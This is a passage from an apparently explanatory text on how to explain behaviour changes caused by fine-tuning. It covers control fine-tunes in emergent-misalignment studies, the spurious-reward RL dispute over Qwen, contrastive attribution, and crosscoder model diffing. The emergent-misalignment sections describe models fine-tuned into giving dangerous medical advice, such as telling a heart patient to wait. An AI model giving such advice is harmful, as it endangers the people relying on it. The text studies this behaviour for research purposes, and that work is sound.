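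The cooking control is more useful alongside the medical one. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in 40% of its replies after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 12% after good medical advice and 6% after good cooking advice (all invented figures). With the cooking control alone, the whole 34-point difference might look like an effect of bad advice. Adding the medical control splits it into 28 points between bad and good medical advice and 6 points between good medical and good cooking advice.

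A control that matches one dataset may not match another. Costa and Vicente also trained two models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, with good medical advice as the only control. Consistency fell by 38% to 47% after the harmful datasets and by 26% after the control. The extra fall after the medical dataset suggests that the quality of the advice mattered, but the change of topic might also have contributed to the fall after the other two.

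Repeating the same training with another seed shows how large a difference chance can produce, though it doesn't test an explanation itself. Iyer (2026), in *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale*, compared two nearly identical fine-tunes, one of which had 338 extra conversations about computer security, about 0.03% of its training examples. The model trained with the extra conversations averaged 2.29 out of 10 on 17 test questions, and the other averaged 2.06. With only one run of each, we can't tell whether the extra conversations helped or whether two runs on identical data would have differed by as much.

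### When the control shows no significant change

A change that is not statistically significant may still be real. If a control gives no misaligned answers in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing none. Significance also depends on how precisely a gap is measured. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, with one seed for each model, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower (out of 10) after insecure code than after secure code, and Qwen3-30B-Base scored 1.00 points lower. The Llama gap was not significant, while the Qwen gap was highly significant. It would be odd to conclude that insecure code harmed Qwen but not Llama.

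The same caution applies to their proposed remedy of stopping training early. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code control. In five of the seven cases of emergent misalignment, that checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task. This is encouraging, but the checkpoint could still have been less aligned than the control by an amount too small for the test to detect.

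A related mistake is to conclude that the content made the difference because the change is significant in the fine-tuned model but not in the control. Suppose dangerous advice rises by 10 points in the fine-tuned model and by 6 in the control, each with a standard error of 4 (invented numbers). Only the first rise is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the two is just 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7, which is weak evidence that the content mattered. The developer should test that difference directly. To argue that the control did not change, the developer should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the control's change falls below that size.

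Even a precisely measured difference of zero applies only to the questions tested. Zhou's biomedical control showed almost no effect on general prompts, but its difference rose to +0.283 on biomedical ones. Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on insecure code that had been requested likewise looked harmless until the prompt mentioned a class. A control therefore needs testing on prompts that resemble its training data as well as on unrelated ones.

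A control may also show no change because its training had little effect at all. In the EMERGE benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001 across the thirteen harmful datasets. Training it on made-up facts also didn't lead it to make up more facts about new subjects. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA set-up may have had limited effect on this model because of its unusual architecture. If a control fine-tune of such a model also showed no change, that would be weak evidence that the control data was harmless.

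## Comparing with a different pretrained model given the same training

This comparison gives the same training to different pretrained models, whereas a control fine-tune changes the training and keeps the starting model the same. If the resulting models behave differently, the training can't explain the difference, just as a drought can't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not.

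Pretrained models from different developers may differ in pretraining text, size and many other respects, so many explanations remain after this comparison rules one out. A long dispute about reinforcement learning shows how hard it can be to choose among those that remain.

### Rewarding answers at random

GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for maths, has a model write several answers to each question. A checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer from the rewards of the whole group:

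A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards given at random instead of for correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark before training, gained 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse.

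This result raises two questions, and they have different answers.

*Why does Qwen solve more problems after random-reward training than before it?* The reference model in this question is Qwen before training, and the cause is the training run. The random rewards carried no information about maths, but the updates still changed the weights.

*Why did Qwen gain so much when Llama and OLMo models trained in the same way did not?* All the models were trained with random rewards, so something about Qwen must explain the difference.

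The models were trained "in the same way" only in that they shared a procedure. Each trained on answers it had written itself, and a better model writes better answers, so both the starting model and the training material differed.

### Three explanations of Qwen's gain

Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far each update moves the model, was responsible. The rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60% before the rule takes effect, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are random.

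Qwen was right more often when it wrote Python code. It wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any, and got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right less often with code (21%) than without it (40%). Several of the Llama models never wrote any. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved Qwen reliably, though some runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but offered clipping as the explanation in a 2026 revision.

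In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the Qwen experiment and disagreed. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved without it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because under random rewards the larger part has no consistent direction, so a small but steady bias from clipping could still matter over hundreds of steps.

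A second explanation is that Qwen had seen the benchmark during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady gains.

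This is strong evidence of a leak, but weaker evidence that the leak explains the whole gain. Long arithmetic expressions are new, but they also differ from competition problems in other ways, and writing code that never runs may not help with them. Some of the gain may also appear because the starting score was measured too low, a concern that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise about published results.

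In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the model. Copying activations from a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards into the original Qwen restored much of the accuracy gain, but the same procedure restored very little in Llama. They conclude that Qwen's middle layers retrieve stored answers. However, they treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They also used MinervaMath as one of their two examples of contaminated benchmarks, although Wu and colleagues' completion test had found almost no sign of a leak there (0.37%).

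The third explanation is that stronger models gain from random rewards anyway. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question and c of them are correct. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the push towards correct answers is lost, on average, when coin flips replace correct rewards:

expected loss = c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Chen and colleagues argue that a stronger model suffers less from misplaced rewards and so is more likely to improve. But the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 answers are correct, so the formula alone doesn't show that strong models lose less than very weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose less through rewards for wrong answers in particular. The expected loss equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given. This may explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but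 not why they improve it.

Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its unclipped training broke down. A smaller, weaker Qwen-Math model did not improve as much. So belonging to the Qwen family seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gain. But the Llama result doesn't rule out a leak, because Chen and colleagues say this model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

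The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty rewards and call the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so researchers know much less about how other models respond.

### Identical answers and identical coin flips

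Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed the difference in training material. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture, which included material focused on particular tasks.

Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 computer-generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers saved these answers, called rollouts, and assigned each a reward by coin flip. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers. Whenever the two checkpoints trained on the same set, they received the same rewards and initial LoRA weights. The researchers repeated all four combinations of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and tested the models on 200 other problems.

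| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score | Runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% | 2 of 16 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% | 6 of 16 |

In one run, training on answers written by the earlier checkpoint raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%. The earlier checkpoint, trained on its own answers, had not risen above 9.5% by the end of training.

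The two checkpoints were trained on the same rollouts with the same rewards, so by Lipton's difference condition, neither the rollouts nor the rewards can explain why the checkpoints responded differently. Any wrong answer that happened to earn a reward in one training history also earned it in the other. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many wrong answers a model produces that could be rewarded, so it can't explain this contrast. It could still help explain why the later checkpoint gained more from its own answers than from the earlier checkpoint's, and it could also apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, where each model trains on its own answers.

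Mao and colleagues didn't use clipping in this experiment, so clipping can't be necessary for every gain from random rewards. Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation because the problems were newly generated, although OLMo may have been trained on similar ones. The remaining possible explanations are differences between the checkpoints, and there are far fewer of these than between Qwen and Llama because the checkpoints share nearly all their training history. The experiment doesn't identify which internal property matters.

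The statistical evidence is less impressive than the best runs. Mao and colleagues planned six tests, and only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In that test, training on the earlier checkpoint's answers changed the later checkpoint's score more, in either direction, by an average of 13.6 points compared with 1.8. Six of those 16 runs ended at 5% or below, so the later checkpoint could also get much worse.

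Even this result depends on how the researchers scored the answers. Some models answered a question, then invented and answered another, and the main scorer could pick up the wrong number. A second scorer ignored everything from the invented question onward. With this scorer, the earlier checkpoint started ahead, at 41.5% against 14.5%. After training on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint fell to 28.8% on average and the later one rose to 38.4%. The earlier checkpoint now changed by more than 10 points in 12 of 16 runs, and the later one in 8.

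The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the later checkpoint is more responsive in general. But the two checkpoints did respond differently to the same material with both scorers. The second scorer's results also count against the idea that stronger models gain more, since the checkpoint that started higher declined, although nobody has validated that scorer.

### When weak training signals are enough

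Besides the result with random rewards, researchers have reported other surprising results, such as that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset, or that a model can learn well from wrong answers alone. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such claims on several models and kinds of task. They found that many hold only where the pretrained model already has strong "model-task alignment", which they measure by pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Where alignment was weak, the models learned little from these methods, but standard reinforcement learning still worked.

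This is an interaction like the one in the earlier two-by-two table, since the effect of the training method depends on the starting model. It is also a reason to check, before crediting a new method, whether the pretrained model can already solve most of the test problems in a few attempts. If it can, even a poor training signal may raise its score.

*Mirage or Method?* helps predict where weak signals will work, but alignment doesn't settle the dispute about Qwen. A model could have a high pass@k because it is good at maths, has a useful habit such as writing code, or has memorized the answers, and each of these explanations could account for the pattern.

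### Did fine-tuning create the behaviour or only elicit it?

Researchers often say that fine-tuning "elicited" a behaviour if the pretrained model could already do it, and "created" it if not. Much of Qwen's improvement looks elicited. Shao and colleagues made the original model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python, and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from adding an irrelevant prompt.

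Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo checkpoint with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Four of 32 runs gained more than 10 points on real problems, and the best rose from about 20% to 68.5%. The average score fell slightly, so this is not a reliable way to improve a model. But neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught the model arithmetic, so the successful runs must have drawn on what it had learned earlier. When the researchers also removed the instruction, no run changed by more than 10 points.

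A gain can be "elicited" and still be caused by fine-tuning. "Random rewards improved Qwen's score" and "Qwen's pretraining explains why random rewards helped it" can both be true, because the first compares Qwen with itself before fine-tuning and the second compares it with a different pretrained model given the same training.

Claims that training created an ability need at least as much care. With correct rewards, the OLMo checkpoint from the end of main pretraining gained 79.5 points on average from a starting score of 2.5%. Some of that gain may have come from learning to stop after giving an answer, because the same checkpoint scored 41.5% under the second scorer before any training. A much earlier checkpoint, saved after 34 billion tokens, gained only 0.4 points with correct rewards, so the rewards alone were not enough to produce the later checkpoint's large gain.

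A developer could first sample the original model many times, with several different prompts, to find out whether fine-tuning on bad medical advice created the tendency to tell heart patients to wait. If some of the answers advise waiting, the fine-tuning at least partly strengthened an existing tendency. If none do, the tendency may be new, or the developer may not have found a prompt that brings it out.

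## Choosing the behaviour to contrast with

A contrastive question needs an alternative behaviour as well as a reference model. The model that told the patient to wait could instead have told him to call an ambulance, declined to give medical advice, or continued writing his message instead of answering it. The explanation for "wait" can differ depending on which alternative it is compared with, even within the same fine-tuned model.

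We can see why from how a transformer computes its logits. It builds them from a running sum, so if we ignore a rescaling step near the end, we can split each logit into the amounts that different internal features add. The table shows this split for four possible first words of the reply, using invented numbers. "Sorry" begins a refusal, and "Also" begins a ramble.

| Internal feature | "Wait" | "Call" | "Sorry" | "Also" |
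|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays down symptoms | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers medical questions directly | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Replies to the patient instead of continuing his message | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total logit | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The logit for "Wait" is 3 higher than the logit for "Call", and the whole difference comes from playing down symptoms. It is 4 higher than the logit for "Sorry", with 3 of the 4 coming from answering medical questions directly, and 6 higher than the logit for "Also", with 4 of the 6 coming from replying to the patient.

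Looking only at the logit for "Wait" would be misleading. The feature for playing down symptoms adds less to that logit than either of the other two features, but it is the only one that changes the difference between the "Wait" and "Call" logits. A feature that added 10 to every logit would contribute the most to "Wait" but change no probabilities, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

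To find what fine-tuning changed, we need the same difference in both models:

change = [z(wait) − z(call)] in the fine-tuned model − [z(wait) − z(call)] in the reference model

In the earlier invented example, "wait" was 2 logits behind "call" before further training and 1 ahead afterwards, so the change is 3 logits. A feature that contributes equally in both models cancels out of this change. If the model already replied to patients before its medical training, that habit, and not the medical training, explains why it outputs "wait" rather than rambling.

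A reply's first word only roughly indicates its behaviour, since "I" can begin both "I would call an ambulance" and "I can't give medical advice". To contrast whole behaviours, a developer can sample many replies, sort them by what they advise, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the rates of two behaviours. This corresponds to a logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between two words' probabilities.

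### Changing the foil in a classifier

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, built a foil into the analysis of fine-tuned text classifiers. Such a classifier turns a text into a vector h and has a weight vector w for each label. The logit for a label is w · h, so the choice between two labels depends on a single direction:

u = w(fact) − w(foil)

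The classifier favours the fact whenever u · h is positive. Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of h that lies along u:

C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

Anything at right angles to u adds equally to both logits, so discarding it leaves the choice between these two labels unchanged. To test whether a feature matters to that choice, the researchers remove the feature and measure how far the fact's share of the two probabilities falls:

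δ = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − q(fact) / [q(fact) + q(foil)]

Here p is a probability before the removal and q is a probability after it. In an invented example, if the fact's probability falls from 60% to 30% and the foil's rises from 20% to 30%, the fact's share of their combined probability falls from 75% to 50%, so δ is 0.25.

One of their classifiers judges whether a second sentence follows from a first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Such classifiers tend to choose entailment when the two sentences share words. Removing the information about shared words gave a δ of 0.433 with neutral as the foil, but only 0.006 with contradiction as the foil. Word overlap therefore helps explain why the classifier chose entailment rather than neutral, but hardly helps explain why it didn't choose contradiction. The 0.006 applies only to the final layer, and earlier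 layers could have used the overlap in ways this method can't detect.

The choice of foil also matters when checking for bias. Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns in short biographies that a second classifier sorted by profession. For biographies it had labelled "paralegal", masking lowered that label's share by 10.5 percentage points against "attorney" but by only 0.02 against "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. Someone who tested only the contrast with composers would have concluded that gender made no difference.

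### Changing the foil in a language model

A classifier chooses among a few labels, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, scored each input word by its effect on the difference between two outputs:

S(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [q(target) − q(foil)] · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector for the input word, q is the model's output for a token, and the gradient ∇ measures how much the difference responds to small changes in xᵢ.

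Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Without a foil, methods that score the input words usually give the highest score to the last one, here "from", which explains little beyond why the next word ends in "-ing". The word "dog" stood out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when it was "walking".

Related foils can share an explanation, so a developer may need one for each kind of foil rather than one for each word. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by which input words mattered, and related foils often ended up in the same group. For the target "black", one group consisted mostly of other colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English".

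They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary one and 65.6% with a contrastive one. With a second method of explanation, the figures were 63.1% for ordinary explanations and 64.6% for contrastive ones. The advantage over ordinary explanations was statistically significant but small, and a task with two options suits explanations that compare two options.

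Later tests of the approach have had mixed results. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with and without a foil for models fine-tuned to identify five medical professions. The two kinds of explanation correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 for the RoBERTa models and 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes its answer as text. With two labels, the correlation was above 0.99, presumably because an explanation for one label is also one against the other. The choice of foil seems to matter more when a model has more alternatives, as a chat assistant does.

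Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used logit differences to explain mistakes by more recent models. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after the user had forbidden commas, and the foil was " and". When the researchers tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.51 of the ten most influential input tokens stayed the same. This is consistent with the "barking" example, because the foils in each case were all plausible corrections of the same mistake, whereas "crying" and "walking" differ from "barking" in different ways.

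Tan and colleagues accepted a replacement word as a foil only if the model answered correctly after it. For 67.3% of the mistakes on IFEval, a test of following instructions, they found no such word. Some of these models may have been too weak to recover, but a mistake can also develop over several sentences, in which case no single word makes a good foil.

The same method can follow one contrast through training. Tan and colleagues took mistakes made by an early fine-tuning checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think, measured the same word pairs in later checkpoints, and found that the preference for the wrong word steadily weakened. Part of that decline may be a selection effect, because they kept only cases where the early checkpoint preferred the wrong word by more than 1 logit. Pairs chosen at a late checkpoint might show mistakes that training had introduced.

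### When the change to be explained did not happen

In van Fraassen's terms, a contrastive question does not arise if its foil is true. If the original model could already solve a problem, the question "Why does the model solve this problem now, when it failed before?" has no correct answer, and the right response is to reject it.

This matters in practice because a plausible cause is nearly always available. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven prominent papers that reported reasoning gains from reinforcement learning, including the random-reward study by Shao and colleagues. In most of them, the models' scores before training were well below those in Qwen's own reports or in standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did in those tests.

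Shao and colleagues used a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while the standardized figure was 64.3%. The table shows the gains recalculated with the standardized starting score and the same scores after training. It uses the gains that Chandak and colleagues quote, which include 28.8 points for correct rewards rather than the 29.1 in the later abstract of Shao and colleagues' paper.

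| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 13.9 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers to a single example | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Random choice | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answers in the required format | 16.4 | 1.5 |

Less than a third of the gain from random rewards remains. The gain from rewarding format nearly disappears. The remaining 1.5 points amounts to 7 or 8 problems out of 500, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points for a single score near 65% on that many problems.

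These corrected gains are not reliable estimates either, because they compare a score from one test set-up with a score from another. The better set-up might also raise the trained model's score. If it added the same 14.9 points after training as before, the original gain of 21.4 would be right. If training had mainly taught the model to cope with a poor set-up, the better one would add much less. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores rather than testing the trained models again, so they can't tell which is true. Their review does show that the papers had not established how much there was to explain. The reviewers asked that future papers release the trained models and their individual answers, which would let others check.

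*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, notes that papers may report different starting scores because models are sensitive to prompts. The irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points was meaningless placeholder text, and it did better than Qwen's default prompt. If that gain starts from 49.4%, the untrained model reaches 68.8%, two points below its score after training with random rewards.

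The model's starting score of 64.3% therefore depends on the prompt, and the foil behaviour has to include that prompt. "Why does the trained model solve more problems with this prompt?" may be a good question, and "because it learned the required format" may be the answer. But a claim that training improved the model's reasoning needs a different foil, namely failing the problems even with a good prompt.

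### Prompt format and sampling settings

Sampling settings can change the size of a contrast even when neither model changes. Developers usually divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax function. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the word with the highest logit. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which "wait" is 2 logits behind "call" before fine-tuning and 1 ahead afterward, and counts only those two words.

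| Temperature | Original model says "wait" | Fine-tuned model says "wait" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.5 | 2% | 88% | 86 points |
| 1 | 12% | 73% | 61 points |
| 2 | 27% | 62% | 35 points |

Temperature 0 can also hide a change. If fine-tuning had moved "wait" only from 2 logits behind "call" to half a logit behind, both models would always output "call" at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the share of "wait" would rise from 12% to 38%.

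Chandak and colleagues suspect other causes too, including low limits on answer length and software that fails to find the answer in the text. With a low limit, a model that learns to write shorter answers can appear to have learned mathematics. Their own comparison has a similar weakness because some of Qwen's official scores came from prompts with worked examples, and the trained models may not have had any. They reply that training that improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

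Format is harder to equalize when one model is a chat assistant. Assistants are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply, and a pretrained model may not have been trained on those markers. Whether or not the prompt uses the template, its format may therefore be unfamiliar to one of the two models. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues describe the gains from random rewards as specific to certain settings, such as Qwen base models with a chat template.

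Small differences in format can obscure a contrast inside a model. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) used a second prompt as the foil. He subtracted a model's activations for "The cold dog was" from those for "The hot dog was" and listed the words that the difference favoured. In a middle layer, the highest food word ranked third, but it fell to twelfth when only the second prompt began with a lowercase "t". The ranking recovered in later layers. Tuomi describes what such a contrast brings out as "chosen, not discovered". A chat template changes far more than one letter, so a team comparing an assistant with its pretrained model should check whether a difference holds in several formats.

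### Whether a pretrained model gives advice at all

Two models can answer in the same format while doing different things. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue that we can't treat a pretrained model's output as an attempt at a correct answer, because its training rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are correct. Better pretraining text doesn't remove the problem, because even a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. Chan and colleagues found passages like this in the text used to train OLMo models.

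A pretrained model that continues a patient's message with "wait a few days" might be giving advice, which is the behaviour we wanted to compare, but it might instead be imitating a careless forum user or beginning a textbook example of what not to do.

Correct outputs are just as ambiguous. Chan and colleagues discuss a known mechanism that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by picking the name that has not yet been repeated. The same rule would complete both "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", but only the first conclusion is valid. A researcher who tried only the first syllogism might conclude that the model could reason, and one who tried only the second might conclude that it had a systematic bias.

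Chan and colleagues are right that a low score from a pretrained model doesn't show a lack of ability, but their argument still allows some comparisons with pretrained models. Several worked examples with correct answers make another correct answer the most likely continuation, so the test comes closer to measuring what the model was trained to do. We can also compare the probabilities the two models assign. For example, we can ask why the fine-tuned model gives "wait" a higher probability than the pretrained model does after the same text, provided we don't describe this as a change in advice. For a question about advice, a control fine-tune or an earlier assistant is a safer reference model.

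### Which foil people assume

When an explanation doesn't state its foil, readers supply one. Besch and Gerstenberg found that people mainly choose something that could have happened instead. One of their stories suggests why this differs from what people expected beforehand. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would help more than the window. A reader might expect Frank to act, but once Sally opens the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, a safety team might expect a model to decline a medical question, but they may think instead of the better advice it could have given after they read that it said "wait".

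Stating the foil also makes people's explanations shorter. Eberle and colleagues asked people to mark the words in a biography that showed someone's profession. People marked about eight words when asked why the person was a surgeon, for example, and about four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. In one surgeon's biography, they no longer marked "medical degree", since physicians have one too. But people who answered different versions of the question agreed with each other about as well as people who answered the same version, and Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively unless asked to.

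Language models are less dependable at guessing the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave four of them the same 15 stories, each with three possible foils. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most common human answer in 12 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two smaller models did so in 6 and 5, about the same as random guessing. Newer models may do better, but a team that asks one language model why another told a patient to wait should still write "rather than call an ambulance" into the question. Otherwise, the team may get a good explanation of why the other model didn't decline to answer.

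## Learned dictionaries that sort features by model

Some tools for comparing two models have a foil built in. The best known is the crosscoder, which breaks both models' activations into latents that researchers hope each correspond to one concept. Researchers label each latent as belonging to one model or to both. Suppose a developer compares the patient's model with its pretrained model and finds a latent for playing down symptoms that is labeled as belonging only to the fine-tuned model. That latent could explain why the model says "wait", but only if the label is correct.

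### How a crosscoder works

An activation has a few thousand numbers, but a model seems to represent many more concepts than that by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this overlap in one model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents.

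Lindsey and colleagues extended the idea to two models with the crosscoder. In the usual case, one is a pretrained ("base") model and the other is the chat model that developers made from it. The crosscoder works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text x, and the crosscoder takes an activation from the same layer of each, h(base) and h(chat).
2. An encoder turns the two activations into one list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, which measure how active each latent is. Most of them are zero. Both models share this list.
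3. Two decoders rebuild the activations from the list. Each latent j has one direction for each model, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat). The rebuilt base activation is the sum of fⱼ dⱼ(base) over all latents, plus a constant, and the rebuilt chat activation is the same sum with dⱼ(chat).

Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to reduce a loss, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as

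loss = ‖error(base)‖² + ‖error(chat)‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. The error terms penalize inaccurate reconstruction. The last term, the L1 penalty, increases the loss when latents are active, so the crosscoder uses few of them.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's chat and base directions, which encourages latents that serve only one model. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0. Lengthening the base direction to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length would rise by only about 0.005, because √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005.

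After training, researchers compare the two lengths:

Δ = ½ (1 + [‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖] / the larger of the two)

Δ is 1 if the base direction has no length, 0 if the chat direction has none, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, label a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A latent can therefore be labeled "chat-only" even if its base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction.

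### What "chat-only" claims about the base model

The label is a contrastive claim that the chat model represents a concept and the base model has no counterpart to it. If the claim is true and the concept affects the reply, the concept meets Lipton's difference condition.

But Δ measures only the crosscoder's directions. A base direction of zero length means the crosscoder did not use this latent to rebuild the base model's activations. The concept could still be in those activations, and Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can hide it.

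*Complete Shrinkage* happens when the base model has the concept but more weakly. In an invented example, a concept adds a step of length 1 to the chat model's activations and a step of length 0.3, in the same direction, to the base model's. The latent's activation is 1 and λ is 0.6. A base direction of length 0.3 gives zero base error but a penalty of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A length of 0 gives an error of 0.3² = 0.09 and no penalty. The total is lower at length 0 than at 0.3 or any length in between. Training therefore removes the base direction, and Δ rises to 1, even though the base model has 30% as much of the concept as the chat model.

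*Latent Decoupling* can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept adds a vector of length 1 to each model's activations. The crosscoder could learn one shared latent, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. It could also learn a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same texts, with a penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1) = 2λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their loss is equal and training does not favor the shared latent, which is the correct solution.

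### Testing the label with Latent Scaling

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues measure how much of its chat direction the base activations contain. They multiply the latent's contribution by a number β and find the value that fits best over many texts:

β(base) = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base)(x)‖²

They calculate β(chat) in the same way from the chat activations, then take the ratio:

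ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means that the base model has little of this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has as much as the chat model. To find out why a label is false, they repeat the test on two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder's other latents fail to rebuild, which is where a concept ends up after Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses what the crosscoder does rebuild, so it is high after Latent Decoupling, when a different latent has taken over the concept in the base model. The ratios for the invented examples are:

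| What happened | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three latents have a Δ of 1, so the original label can't distinguish them.

### How many chat-only latents survived

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, but the researchers counted 2,132 of these (67%) as false because their ν was above 0.6. Requiring both the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio to be below 0.6 left 982 latents, while stricter thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 left 201 and 13.

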